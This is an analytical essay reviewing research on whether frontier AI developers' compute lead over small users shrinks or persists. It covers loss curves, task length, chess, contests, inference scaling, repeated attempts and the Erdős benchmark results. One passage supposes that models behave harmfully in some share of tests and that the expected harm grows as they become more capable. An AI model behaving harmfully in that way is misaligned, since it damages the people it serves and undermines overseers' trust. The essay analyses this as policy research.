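The cost of generating a token depends mainly on how many parameters the model has. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can run a model ten times as large for the same money. Training a model that size in the Chinchilla proportions also takes ten times as much data, so the user gets a model trained with 100 times as much compute.

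Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of inference falls ninefold each year, the slowest estimate they had. Squaring nine gives 81, and better training algorithms multiply this by another 2.8, so the effective training compute behind the user's model grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the developer's.

Suppose the best model a user can afford has one ten-thousandth of the frontier model's effective compute. The user gains on the frontier by a factor of 16 each year and catches up in a little over three years. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they count some algorithmic gains twice, but even without the factor of 2.8, the user would catch up in about five years.

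At that point the user can run the frontier model itself, and the difference in loss is zero. This goes further than the first model, in which D(t) stays above zero. But it requires someone to publish the frontier model or sell access to it. If a laboratory keeps its best model for internal use, the user can only catch up with the best model available, however cheap inference becomes.

The second model also assumes that everyone uses an AI system in the same way, with a direct answer to each question. Someone with more compute can let the same system reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues expect diminishing returns there too. They rely on a 2023 proposal that inference compute can substitute for training compute, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. On that assumption, 100 times as much reasoning has the same effect as 100 times as much training, so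 it also removes only about half of the avoidable loss. They warn that long reasoning might be different in kind.

### From loss to test scores

Skill at predicting text matters to users only if it helps a model solve problems. Gundlach and colleagues therefore fitted a curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from international law to religion. The curve is S-shaped. As loss falls, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. As a result, the developer's lead on the test starts small, becomes large and eventually disappears.

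Large developers keep their lead longer on tasks with several steps. If a developer's model answers 80% of questions correctly and a user's model answers 70%, the developer's model will succeed almost twice as often on a task that requires five correct answers in a row (33% versus 17%). In simulations by Gundlach and colleagues, the large developer kept an advantage for longer when a task required more correct answers. Their curve levels off at 80% only because no model in their data scored higher.

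They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. The observer sees the probability each model assigns to every token and accepts a 5% risk of choosing the wrong model. The expected number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, or about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20.

The models do become harder to distinguish, but 220 tokens is only a fairly long paragraph. An ordinary reader, who doesn't see the probabilities, would need much more text, and Gundlach and colleagues include a factor for slower observers. Still, the calculation only weakly supports the idea that the two models become interchangeable.

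### What the market data show

Gundlach and colleagues used Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard to compare the best model overall with the best model that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap between their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then narrowed sharply. The researchers found this striking because the best models increasingly used long and expensive reasoning, which should have widened the gap.

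These data test the second model better than the first. Large companies with large training budgets make many of the models in that price range, so the narrowing shows that good models became cheap to use, but it is weak evidence of what someone could train for $1,000. The prices are also 50 to 100 times the one cent per million tokens in the calculation. Because MMLU-Pro scores cannot exceed 100%, the gap was bound to close once the leading models approached full marks.

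For the first model, Gundlach and colleagues needed to compare AI models by training compute, which companies rarely disclose. They used the number of parameters instead, which is an imperfect substitute because developers can train a small model for unusually long or have it learn from a larger one. They judged the results inconclusive. If anything, the gap between small models and the best ones stayed constant or grew.

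Models with 7 billion parameters were among the best in about 2023, so Gundlach and colleagues would expect the lead over them to peak around 2027. A growing gap before then doesn't refute their model. They acknowledge that the wide gap in the price data for 2023 and 2024, if it reflects a real trend, doesn't fit their training model. In January 2026, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* described the leaderboard data as "suggestive, but still sparse".

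Murray also cites R1, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that matched much larger ones in early 2025 after about $6 million of training. That was cheap for a frontier laboratory, but it is 6,000 times the user's budget in the model.

### What a small difference in loss can hide

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the convergence to both models learning to predict the same human text. There is a limited amount to learn, and as models improve, the abilities they have yet to learn are rarer and narrower. But laboratories also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and on synthetic data, which models generate. Models trained in these ways can learn skills that human text doesn't contain. The floor of 1.7 applies to predicting text, and there may be no such floor for proving theorems or finding flaws in software. Gundlach and colleagues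 write that they are uncertain whether their result holds in these cases.

The model describes only one stage of training. This is a serious limit, because reinforcement learning is now a normal part of making frontier models, and a large developer can spend its extra compute there.

Another limit applies even to ordinary text prediction. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a rare skill barely affects it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and one model gives the right answer a probability of 100% while another gives it 1%. Their losses differ by 4.6 on those tokens, but by only 0.0005 when averaged over all tokens. The loss gap of 0.01 between the developer and the user in year 20 could therefore include about 26 such skills.

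Competition can also magnify a small difference, as Pilz and colleagues noted about trading and litigation. In games such as chess, a player with exponentially growing compute might keep increasing its lead over its opponents. Gundlach and colleagues accept this but note that returns to compute may diminish again as players approach perfect play.

### Whether small users get the same gains

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group, is the most direct published response. It proves that the result depends on how one measures performance, so convergence in loss doesn't imply convergence in everything people care about. It also updates the parameters so that each year hardware improves 1.36-fold and the developer's spending triples. With the original exponent, that moves the peak only from 3.3 to 3.5 years.

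The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms is harder to defend. The 2.8-fold annual figure comes from a study that credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small training runs. Its explanation is that the most important innovations, above all the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use, help more as compute increases. The experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about large ones are extrapolations.

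*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers the same possibility but could not test it, because it lacked data on frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large training runs as established. It adds that researchers facing a lasting shortage of compute might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

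The cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a more direct check. The developer of nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply, estimated in a January 2026 post quoted by Willison that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He said he could now beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. At the 3.92-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the cost would have fallen to about $3. This is only one case, and someone else may find a cheaper method, but the training run is close in size to the one in Gundlach and colleagues' model.

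Putting slower gains for the user into the formula, while the developer's effective compute still grows 14-fold a year, changes the results considerably:

| User's yearly gain | Lead at its peak | Lead in year 10 | Lead in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92-fold (original assumption) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2.5-fold (rate for GPT-2) | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 1.4-fold (better hardware only) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

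Fogelson and colleagues reply that unequal gains don't change the long-run outcome. In their model, an algorithm that helps large training runs more has the same effect as faster growth in the developer's spending, and the developer is still limited by the floor. Secret algorithms don't prevent convergence either, as long as some progress still reaches everyone. The table supports them, since the lead eventually shrinks in every row. But with hardware gains alone, the lead after 20 years is still larger than its peak in the original model, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time.

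### A temporary lead and what to do with it

Pilz and colleagues hoped that the largest developers would discover dangerous capabilities first and have time to prepare defences. Gundlach and colleagues see a similar opportunity, which they call a "governance window", but expect it to close. While only a few companies have a large advantage, governments can regulate them and the companies can learn to make powerful models safe. A safety-minded developer could lengthen its head start by investing more. A small group can also accumulate power during this period.

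Jayson Lynch, one of the three researchers, drew a similar lesson for business. He told Murray, "You can think of scale as a short-term strategy." On this view, a company should use its temporary lead to build something lasting, such as a product adapted to its own data.

Rules that limit compute would become less effective. The European Union has singled out models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the United States has singled out those trained with more than 10^26. At the original rates, the $1,000 user would match a 10^25-FLOP model built with year-0 methods after about eight and a half years, using a training run about 6,000 times too small to reach the European threshold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments might have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well, or monitor far more computing hardware than they do now.

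## Whether extra capability keeps its value

The developer's lead over the $1,000 user shrank because loss cannot fall below a minimum. Fogelson and colleagues show that on some measures without a limit, the gap between the same two models grows forever.

They give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be right, so the agent's success rate can't rise above 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure, and the length of a job has no upper limit. As models improve, the first engineer will notice less and less difference between a frontier model and a cheap one, while the second will keep gaining from larger models.

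### When the gap has to close

Let P(C) be the performance of a model trained with effective compute C. Fogelson and colleagues assume that P is smooth and never falls as C rises, which is reasonable because a developer whose new model turns out worse can keep the old one. The user's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the developer's by a larger factor, b. If both start with C₀, the developer's lead after t years is:

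D(t) = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

If the measure is bounded, so that performance has a maximum, the developer's lead D(t) always shrinks towards zero. Both models get ever more compute, so both approach that maximum. The lead can't be larger than the gap between the user's model and the maximum, and that gap closes. The size of the budgets and the shape of the curve affect only how long this takes.

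The proof requires both models to be on the same curve. If a laboratory had private data that raised the maximum for its models, the gap would remain, but it would come from the data rather than the hardware.

On an unbounded measure, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that P(C) ÷ log log C tends to zero. (The theorem also excludes curves that keep speeding up and slowing down.) After many years, the logarithms of the two sides' compute are roughly t × log b and t × log a. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log b ÷ log a. Taking a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, which is why log log C is the dividing line. At the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues used, 14-fold and 3.92-fold a year, the difference is 0.66.

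Log log C grows extremely slowly. A million-fold increase in compute, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, raises it from 3.83 to 4.09. For the gap to close, an unbounded measure would have to grow even more slowly, and none that Fogelson and colleagues review does so as training compute rises. In practice, whether the gap closes therefore usually depends only on whether the measure has a maximum.

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. The developer's lead on a mighty measure doesn't necessarily grow, because the gap may settle at a constant, as it does when the measure is log log C.

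The same division holds if compute grows more slowly, as a power of time, though convergence then takes longer. If the developer's spending stopped growing because its revenue couldn't keep up, its lead would stay constant on a measure that rises with log C, as in Pilz and colleagues' example, but would vanish on one that rises with log log C.

### One lead on two measures

Suppose a model's error rate per step of a task falls with compute C as C^(−0.155), the exponent Gundlach and colleagues used for loss. If a large holder has 1,000 times an independent user's compute, its model makes 1000^0.155 = 2.9 times fewer mistakes. If the user's model errs on 0.1% of steps, the large holder's errs on 0.034%.

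For a task of 50 steps, all of which have to be right, the user's model succeeds 0.999^50 = 95% of the time and the large holder's 98%. The length of task that a model completes half the time is:

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − ε)

That gives about 690 steps for the user and 2,020 for the large holder. So the large holder either succeeds on three more tasks in every hundred or handles tasks nearly three times as long.

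The two measures move in opposite directions if both sides then get 1,000 times more compute, and later 1,000 times more again:

| Compute of both sides | 50-step success (user / large holder) | Gap | Length completed half the time (user / large holder) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95.1% / 98.3% | 3.2 points | 690 / 2,020 steps | 1,330 steps |
| 1,000-fold more | 98.3% / 99.4% | 1.1 points | 2,020 / 5,900 steps | 3,880 steps |
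| A million-fold more | 99.4% / 99.8% | 0.4 points | 5,900 / 17,200 steps | 11,300 steps |

Engineers often count reliability in "nines". An error rate of 0.1% is three nines, and 0.01% is four. The large holder in the example is 0.47 of a nine ahead in every row. Fogelson and colleagues think that many test scores are indirect measures of this count. A score flattens as it nears 100%, but the number of nines may still be rising at the same rate. Halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

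### How well the error model holds up

The formula for task length comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). It assumes that every step has the same independent risk of error and that a model never corrects a mistake.

A barely noticeable difference in accuracy on a single step can become large over many steps. One experiment tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each with a number, and on every turn it looks up a word and adds its number to a running total. Of seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, and larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones.

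But the risk per step wasn't constant. When the researchers put wrong totals in a model's record of its earlier turns, it made more mistakes afterwards, and making the model larger didn't fix this. Models that reason before answering were not affected.

METR, a research organisation, provides data on more realistic work. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a human, and estimates the length at which an AI agent succeeds 50% of the time. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. If so, the tasks they complete 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those they complete 50% of the time.

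Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate, gave it up in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the rate falls as a task proceeds. If the user and the large holder still complete 690-step and 2,020-step tasks half the time, but their failure rates decline at about the pace Hamilton estimated, they succeed on 87% and 93% of 50-step tasks instead of 95% and 98%. The gap on short tasks is then about twice as large, although it still closes as both models improve. Ord calls estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time "deeply uncertain", because two curves that fit the data almost equally well give answers that differ 20-fold.

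Users can also complete longer tasks without a better model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had relatively small models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and the models made every one correctly. Each call to a model produced one move, and the system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the right move is:

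pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, raising the margin from three votes to four increases the chance of completing the whole puzzle from about 34% to 99%.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the researchers defined every step in advance and could compare the answers exactly. But on the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel answers did not give the same benefit as using a larger model. A lead in training compute is therefore least secure in work that splits into small steps with answers that are easy to compare.

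### The gap can widen for years first

A theorem about the long run doesn't establish when a gap will close. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's data to show that it may widen for years first. In their example, a frontier developer and a user with a fixed budget start with equal capability at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The length of tasks the developer's AI can complete then doubles every seven months, and the user follows the same path at 55% of the speed.

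Their published parameters give these peaks for the gap in success rates:

| Time the task takes a human | Largest gap in success rate | When the gap peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 points | Early 2025 |
| 1 hour | 34 points | Late 2026 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | Around the start of 2028 |

The gap in task length between the frontier and the independent user grows from under six hours in late 2026 to about 27 hours in early 2028, and it never stops growing. The user eventually catches up on any particular task, but the frontier's advantage peaks later and higher on longer tasks. That advantage will therefore fade for a business that keeps giving AI the same one-hour jobs, but not for one that takes on longer jobs as soon as the frontier allows.

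Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts. METR has reported faster growth since 2024, which would make the four-hour peak come sooner. METR's tasks also cover only programming and AI research and don't measure how many jobs AI could replace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out.

### Ceilings in theory and in use

Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings from practical ones. A model reaches a technical ceiling when it has learned all there is to learn about a task from its training data. They cite a 2017 study in which researchers found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment and thought most applications were still far from it.

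Practical ceilings are more common. A voice-controlled device that accepts a fixed set of commands doesn't become more useful when its model learns rare words, and a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a better model. By the early 2000s, programs could read more than 99% of handwritten digits in a standard test. Once the leaders reach a ceiling like this, smaller developers can catch up.

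Whether a performance ceiling matters in practice depends on how people use the system. Pilz and colleagues also mention face recognition, where error rates have fallen to about one in 1,000 on one standard set of photographs. That is probably good enough to unlock a phone. But a border agency that checked ten million travellers a year would make about 10,000 mistakes at that rate, and would have good reason to pay for a system that made a tenth as many.

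### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine with custom-built chips that searched about 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Special hardware was not essential for winning a single game, since ChessGenius, running on an ordinary PC, had already beaten Kasparov in a rapid game in 1994. In 2002 Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match with Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik.

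In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Its opponents were well below world-champion level, but phones have improved a great deal since. Fogelson and colleagues write that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion.

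A supercomputer is therefore no more useful than a phone for beating a human, but it may still be more useful for beating another engine. Fogelson and colleagues explain the difference with a standard model of competition in which each player holds lottery tickets in proportion to their strength, and one ticket drawn at random decides the winner. Suppose a human holds one ticket, a phone 1,000 and a large computer 10,000. The phone beats the human 99.9% of the time and the large computer 99.99%, but the large computer beats the phone in 91% of their games. The number of tickets has no limit, so a player can keep improving against other engines after its win rate against humans is close to 100%.

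Elo ratings are a logarithmic measure of the ticket count. In the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four, researchers found that Elo ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. When ratings rise this way, multiplying compute also multiplies the number of tickets, so a developer whose compute grows faster pulls further ahead.

Extra thinking time during a chess game brings smaller and smaller gains. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, the engine Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55 Elo points when its time per move doubled from one second to two, but only 34 when it doubled from eight to sixteen. Against an opponent with half the time, those gains give expected scores of about 58% and 55%. All four doublings together added 180 points, enough for an expected score of about 74% against the one-second version. The player with more compute still wins more, but each further doubling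 adds less to its lead.

Draws may limit the advantage further. Stockfish's developers report that when the free chess engine plays an equally strong opponent from a level position, the chance of a draw is nearly 100%. A stronger engine can win only if the other side makes a losing mistake. If engines on ordinary hardware eventually avoid such mistakes, an engine on a supercomputer will get no better results against them.

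### When only rank counts

Some contests reward only the best performer, however small the margin. If a government awards a contract to the model with the highest score, a lead of 0.01 points is worth as much as a lead of 20. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the frontier developer could win every such contest even on a bounded measure, because at any date it is still slightly ahead. The largest holders can therefore always be ahead even as the gap, D(t), tends to zero without reaching it.

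Luck weakens this advantage. In the fixed-budget model, the developer's lead in loss falls from 0.20 at its peak to 0.01 in year 20. Suppose the side with the lower loss wins a contest, but chance shifts each side's loss with a standard deviation of 0.05. The developer would then win 99.8% of contests at the peak and 56% in year 20. Without luck, it would win all of them in both years.

Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading as an example, because a slightly faster trader can take the profit from a tiny mispricing before anyone else. Trades based on longer-term judgements, such as a company's prospects over five years, depend much more on chance. Litigation is also a contest, but its outcome depends on the facts and the law as well as the quality of the argument, so a slightly better AI lawyer should change the outcome of close cases more often than one-sided ones.

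Some security contests are races, in which an attacker may need to find a flaw in a program only an hour before the defender does. But attack and defence also require different abilities. One model may be better at finding flaws and another at repairing them or detecting intruders, so a single ranking of models doesn't determine who wins.

A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead. Pilz and colleagues describe these winner-takes-all effects as a separate advantage. Google, for example, built its Bard chatbot into its search engine and office software, which could make customers reluctant to switch even if a competitor's model were just as good. Early profits can also pay for expansion that lowers costs, or for tactics that shut out smaller rivals. These effects might help a large company continue to dominate the market, but they don't make its AI more powerful.

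### Which measure fits which use

The same model can be far ahead for one purpose and barely ahead for another, so the uses have to be sorted one by one:

| Use | What matters | What happens to a lead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a fixed set of voice commands | Share of commands understood, up to 100% | It loses its value |
| Writing code that a person checks every few hours | Share of stretches that are right, up to 100% | It loses its value |
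| Running a software project unattended | Length of project completed, with no maximum | It keeps its value, unless the work splits into small checkable steps |
| Making millions of automated decisions | Number of costly mistakes | It keeps its value until the remaining mistakes cost less than preventing them |
| Trading on the same signal as competitors | Being first | The leader keeps winning, less often where luck matters |
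| Reproducing a known software vulnerability | Whether the model can do it reliably | It only delays everyone else |
| Attacking many targets at once | Number of targets, with no fixed maximum | It keeps its value |

For many dangerous uses, Fogelson and colleagues think the harm depends mainly on whether a model crosses a threshold. Once a model can do the job, a better one adds little. Their examples include reproducing a vulnerability, running a phishing campaign automatically, assembling a dangerous biological protocol from scattered information, and guiding a novice through the key steps towards a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. As with Pilz and colleagues' Capability X, people with small budgets would also get models that cross the threshold, but later, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving for everyone.

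Export controls on AI chips only delay a country that needs a particular level of capability, but they can keep a country behind permanently if it is trying to win an open-ended competition.

Other parts of the danger have no obvious threshold. An attacker with more compute may be able to hit more targets, work faster or adapt better to an active defender. The expected harm from models' own misbehaviour can also grow even as their test scores improve. If the share of tests in which a model behaves harmfully halves every year, while the damage a typical failure can do triples because models are more capable, the expected harm rises by 50% a year.

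Software engineering, synthetic biology and persuasion remain contested, and Fogelson and colleagues don't assign them to either side. For software, the most useful evidence would be what customers do as cheap models improve. The frontier's lead is losing its value if customers move their existing work to cheaper models and have little use for longer projects, but not if they keep paying more for frontier models to hand over larger projects. Fogelson and colleagues therefore consider the relationship between a developer's revenue and its compute particularly important, though revenue can also reflect customer lock-in.

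In biology, controlled trials could compare how far novices get with models of different strengths. If success levelled off above a certain model strength, a threshold would describe the danger well. For persuasion, researchers would need two experiments. One would test whether stronger models change more minds when nobody argues back. That effect probably has a limit, because some people won't change their minds. The other would set two models against each other before the same audience, as in an election campaign. A small advantage might still decide the result of such a contest.

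## What more hardware buys when everyone has the same model

In most of the comparisons so far, the side with more compute has also had the better-trained model. If a laboratory publishes its best model and everyone runs the same weights, an owner with more hardware can still use the extra capacity for longer reasoning, more attempts at each problem or more copies on separate tasks.

### What a fleet can speed up

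A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a second server can't write the second half of a chain of reasoning while the first server is still writing the first half. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes nearly three hours. An operator can produce each token faster by spreading the model over more chips. But the chips have to exchange results at every step, and eventually adding chips adds more communication time than it saves in arithmetic.

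A thousand servers can make a thousand separate attempts at a problem in the time one server needs for one, or they can work on a thousand unrelated tasks. A large fleet is therefore most useful for work that it can do in parallel. It helps with a single hard problem only if its owner can divide the problem up or gain something from attempting it many times.

### Ord's argument about open weights

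In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Toby Ord asked what it would mean for open-weight models if most further AI progress came from using more compute to answer questions. Unnamed employees of leading laboratories had told reporters that training models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains. OpenAI had also released o1, whose score on a mathematics test rose as it used more compute to answer.

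When a developer publishes a model's weights, users get the results of training for free, but they still pay for every run. An open model that needs a lot of reasoning to perform well is therefore less valuable to them than an equally capable model that needs little, because the developer has already paid for the second model's performance. Suppose two open models do the same work equally well, but one costs 10 cents a task and the other reasons 100 times as long and costs $10. Ten thousand tasks would cost $1,000 with the first and $100,000 with the second.

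Ord concluded that open-weight models could become much less valuable to their users, and also less dangerous. He also expected richer users to get better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute.

Eight months later, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) wrote that the shift would only "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models. Ord made an exception for people who need high performance on just a few tasks, including people who want to misuse a model. In the example, someone with a single task pays $10, which almost anyone could afford. Longer reasoning could also make weaker models dangerous on those few tasks, so there would be more models to misuse. The argument therefore applies mainly to users with a lot of work.

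The Forethought essay gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, a large holder who uses 1,000 times as much inference compute on a problem as an independent user gains the equivalent of about 126 times as much training compute (3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude). The research Ord cites supports any value from 0.5 to 1, which gives a range of about 32 to 1,000 times.

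A thousand eight-chip servers contain 8,000 H100s, less than half a per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They would cost about $22,000 an hour at the October 2026 transaction price. At the rate of progress Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a user with a constant budget would need about three and a half years to gain a factor of 126. So even with identical weights, the large holder could have a substantial lead on any problem it chose to spend this much on.

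But the rule can't be extended indefinitely. It would give a factor of about 5,500 if applied to all of OpenAI's chips, which are equivalent to 218,000 servers, but Ord notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Better methods can delay the leveling off. OpenAI's o3 model was still improving on a set of visual puzzles when it used 10,000 times the compute of the company's smallest reasoning model.

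### Many attempts at one problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% with ten attempts, 63% with 100 and more than 99.9% with 1,000. A user with enough hardware for only ten attempts will usually fail at a problem that an owner with enough for 1,000 will almost certainly solve. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that someone can tell which answer is right.

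Real problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a model solves ten of 100 problems 10% of the time and never solves the other 90, so that it succeeds on 1% of attempts overall. With ten attempts at each problem, it will solve about 6.5 of them, and with a thousand attempts at each, it will solve ten. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that the formula always overstates the results when success rates vary in this way.

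They also calculate that, for a common family of difficulty distributions, the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of the number of attempts, n^(−α), where α is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. If α were 0.5, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth of its size would take 100 times as many attempts.

Recognising the right answer is often harder than producing it. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small open-weight model on a set of mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.44%. But when a majority vote or a second model that scored the answers chose one answer per problem, the extra 9,900 attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

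Voting fails because a model can repeat the same mistake. If it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a larger vote only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. An imperfect checker also struggles when right answers are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept about ten right answers and ten wrong ones. Checking each answer more times doesn't reliably help, since *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that additional checks can reduce accuracy.

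### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Formal mathematics is close to the best case for repeated attempts, because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them for their interest and difficulty, and all were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, without human help or internet access. Each attempt was limited to $300 of compute and 72 hours of work.

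Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used those of an older model, which gave Astra almost twice the budget they had intended. They therefore left out a third solution, which had cost $405.

They then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 problems:

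| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official test, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. This is only a rough guide to how much extra compute helps, because budgets and set-ups varied across the extra attempts.

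The table shows that some problems were much harder than others. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every problem had been equally hard, Astra would have solved about 13 of the 61 problems at that rate. Instead, most of its successes were repeat solutions of the same two problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. AI could therefore solve at least some of the problems that Astra failed to solve, but the release doesn't show whether OpenAI succeeded because of a better model or more compute.

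These results also show how the speed of a single attempt limits a rich user. Each successful attempt used about $9 to $22 of compute an hour, and the $1,384 solution took 84 hours. Nobody could have got that solution in a minute by spending the money faster. Running attempts side by side can still save time. The six solutions to problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, with an average of 11, so someone who had started all six at once would have had an answer after five hours.

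Companies' own accounts can make such results look much cheaper. OpenAI said the tokens needed to solve ten other open problems cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 a problem, whereas Epoch AI's attempts cost about $44,000 for each problem solved.

The two figures measure different things. Epoch AI's includes all the failures, while Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI solutions usually leave out the problems a model failed to solve. Epoch AI also required formal proofs, which can be far longer than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of code to formalise.

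### Success against the token budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how performance changes with compute in several fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than such tests normally allow. The models could revise and resubmit their answers. When a model's working record grew too long, the model continued from a summary of it.

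The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same number of tokens in total. They counted the ten as a success if any was right.

| Test | Usual and extended budget (tokens) | Gain from the extension | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
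| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

How much extra compute helps depends on the task. The software tests already allowed large budgets, so their small gains are weak evidence of how much the first few million tokens help. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference to a single attempt. Ten attempts did much better, but only because the researchers could pick out the good answer afterwards. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

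On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25.2 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the 9.3 points are an overestimate, because they include questions where the model later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Newer models generally gained less from being run ten times. On FrontierMath, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Six models are only weak evidence of a trend. But if it continues, owners of many servers will gain less from attempting a problem many times, and performance will depend more on long chains of reasoning that extra servers can't speed up.

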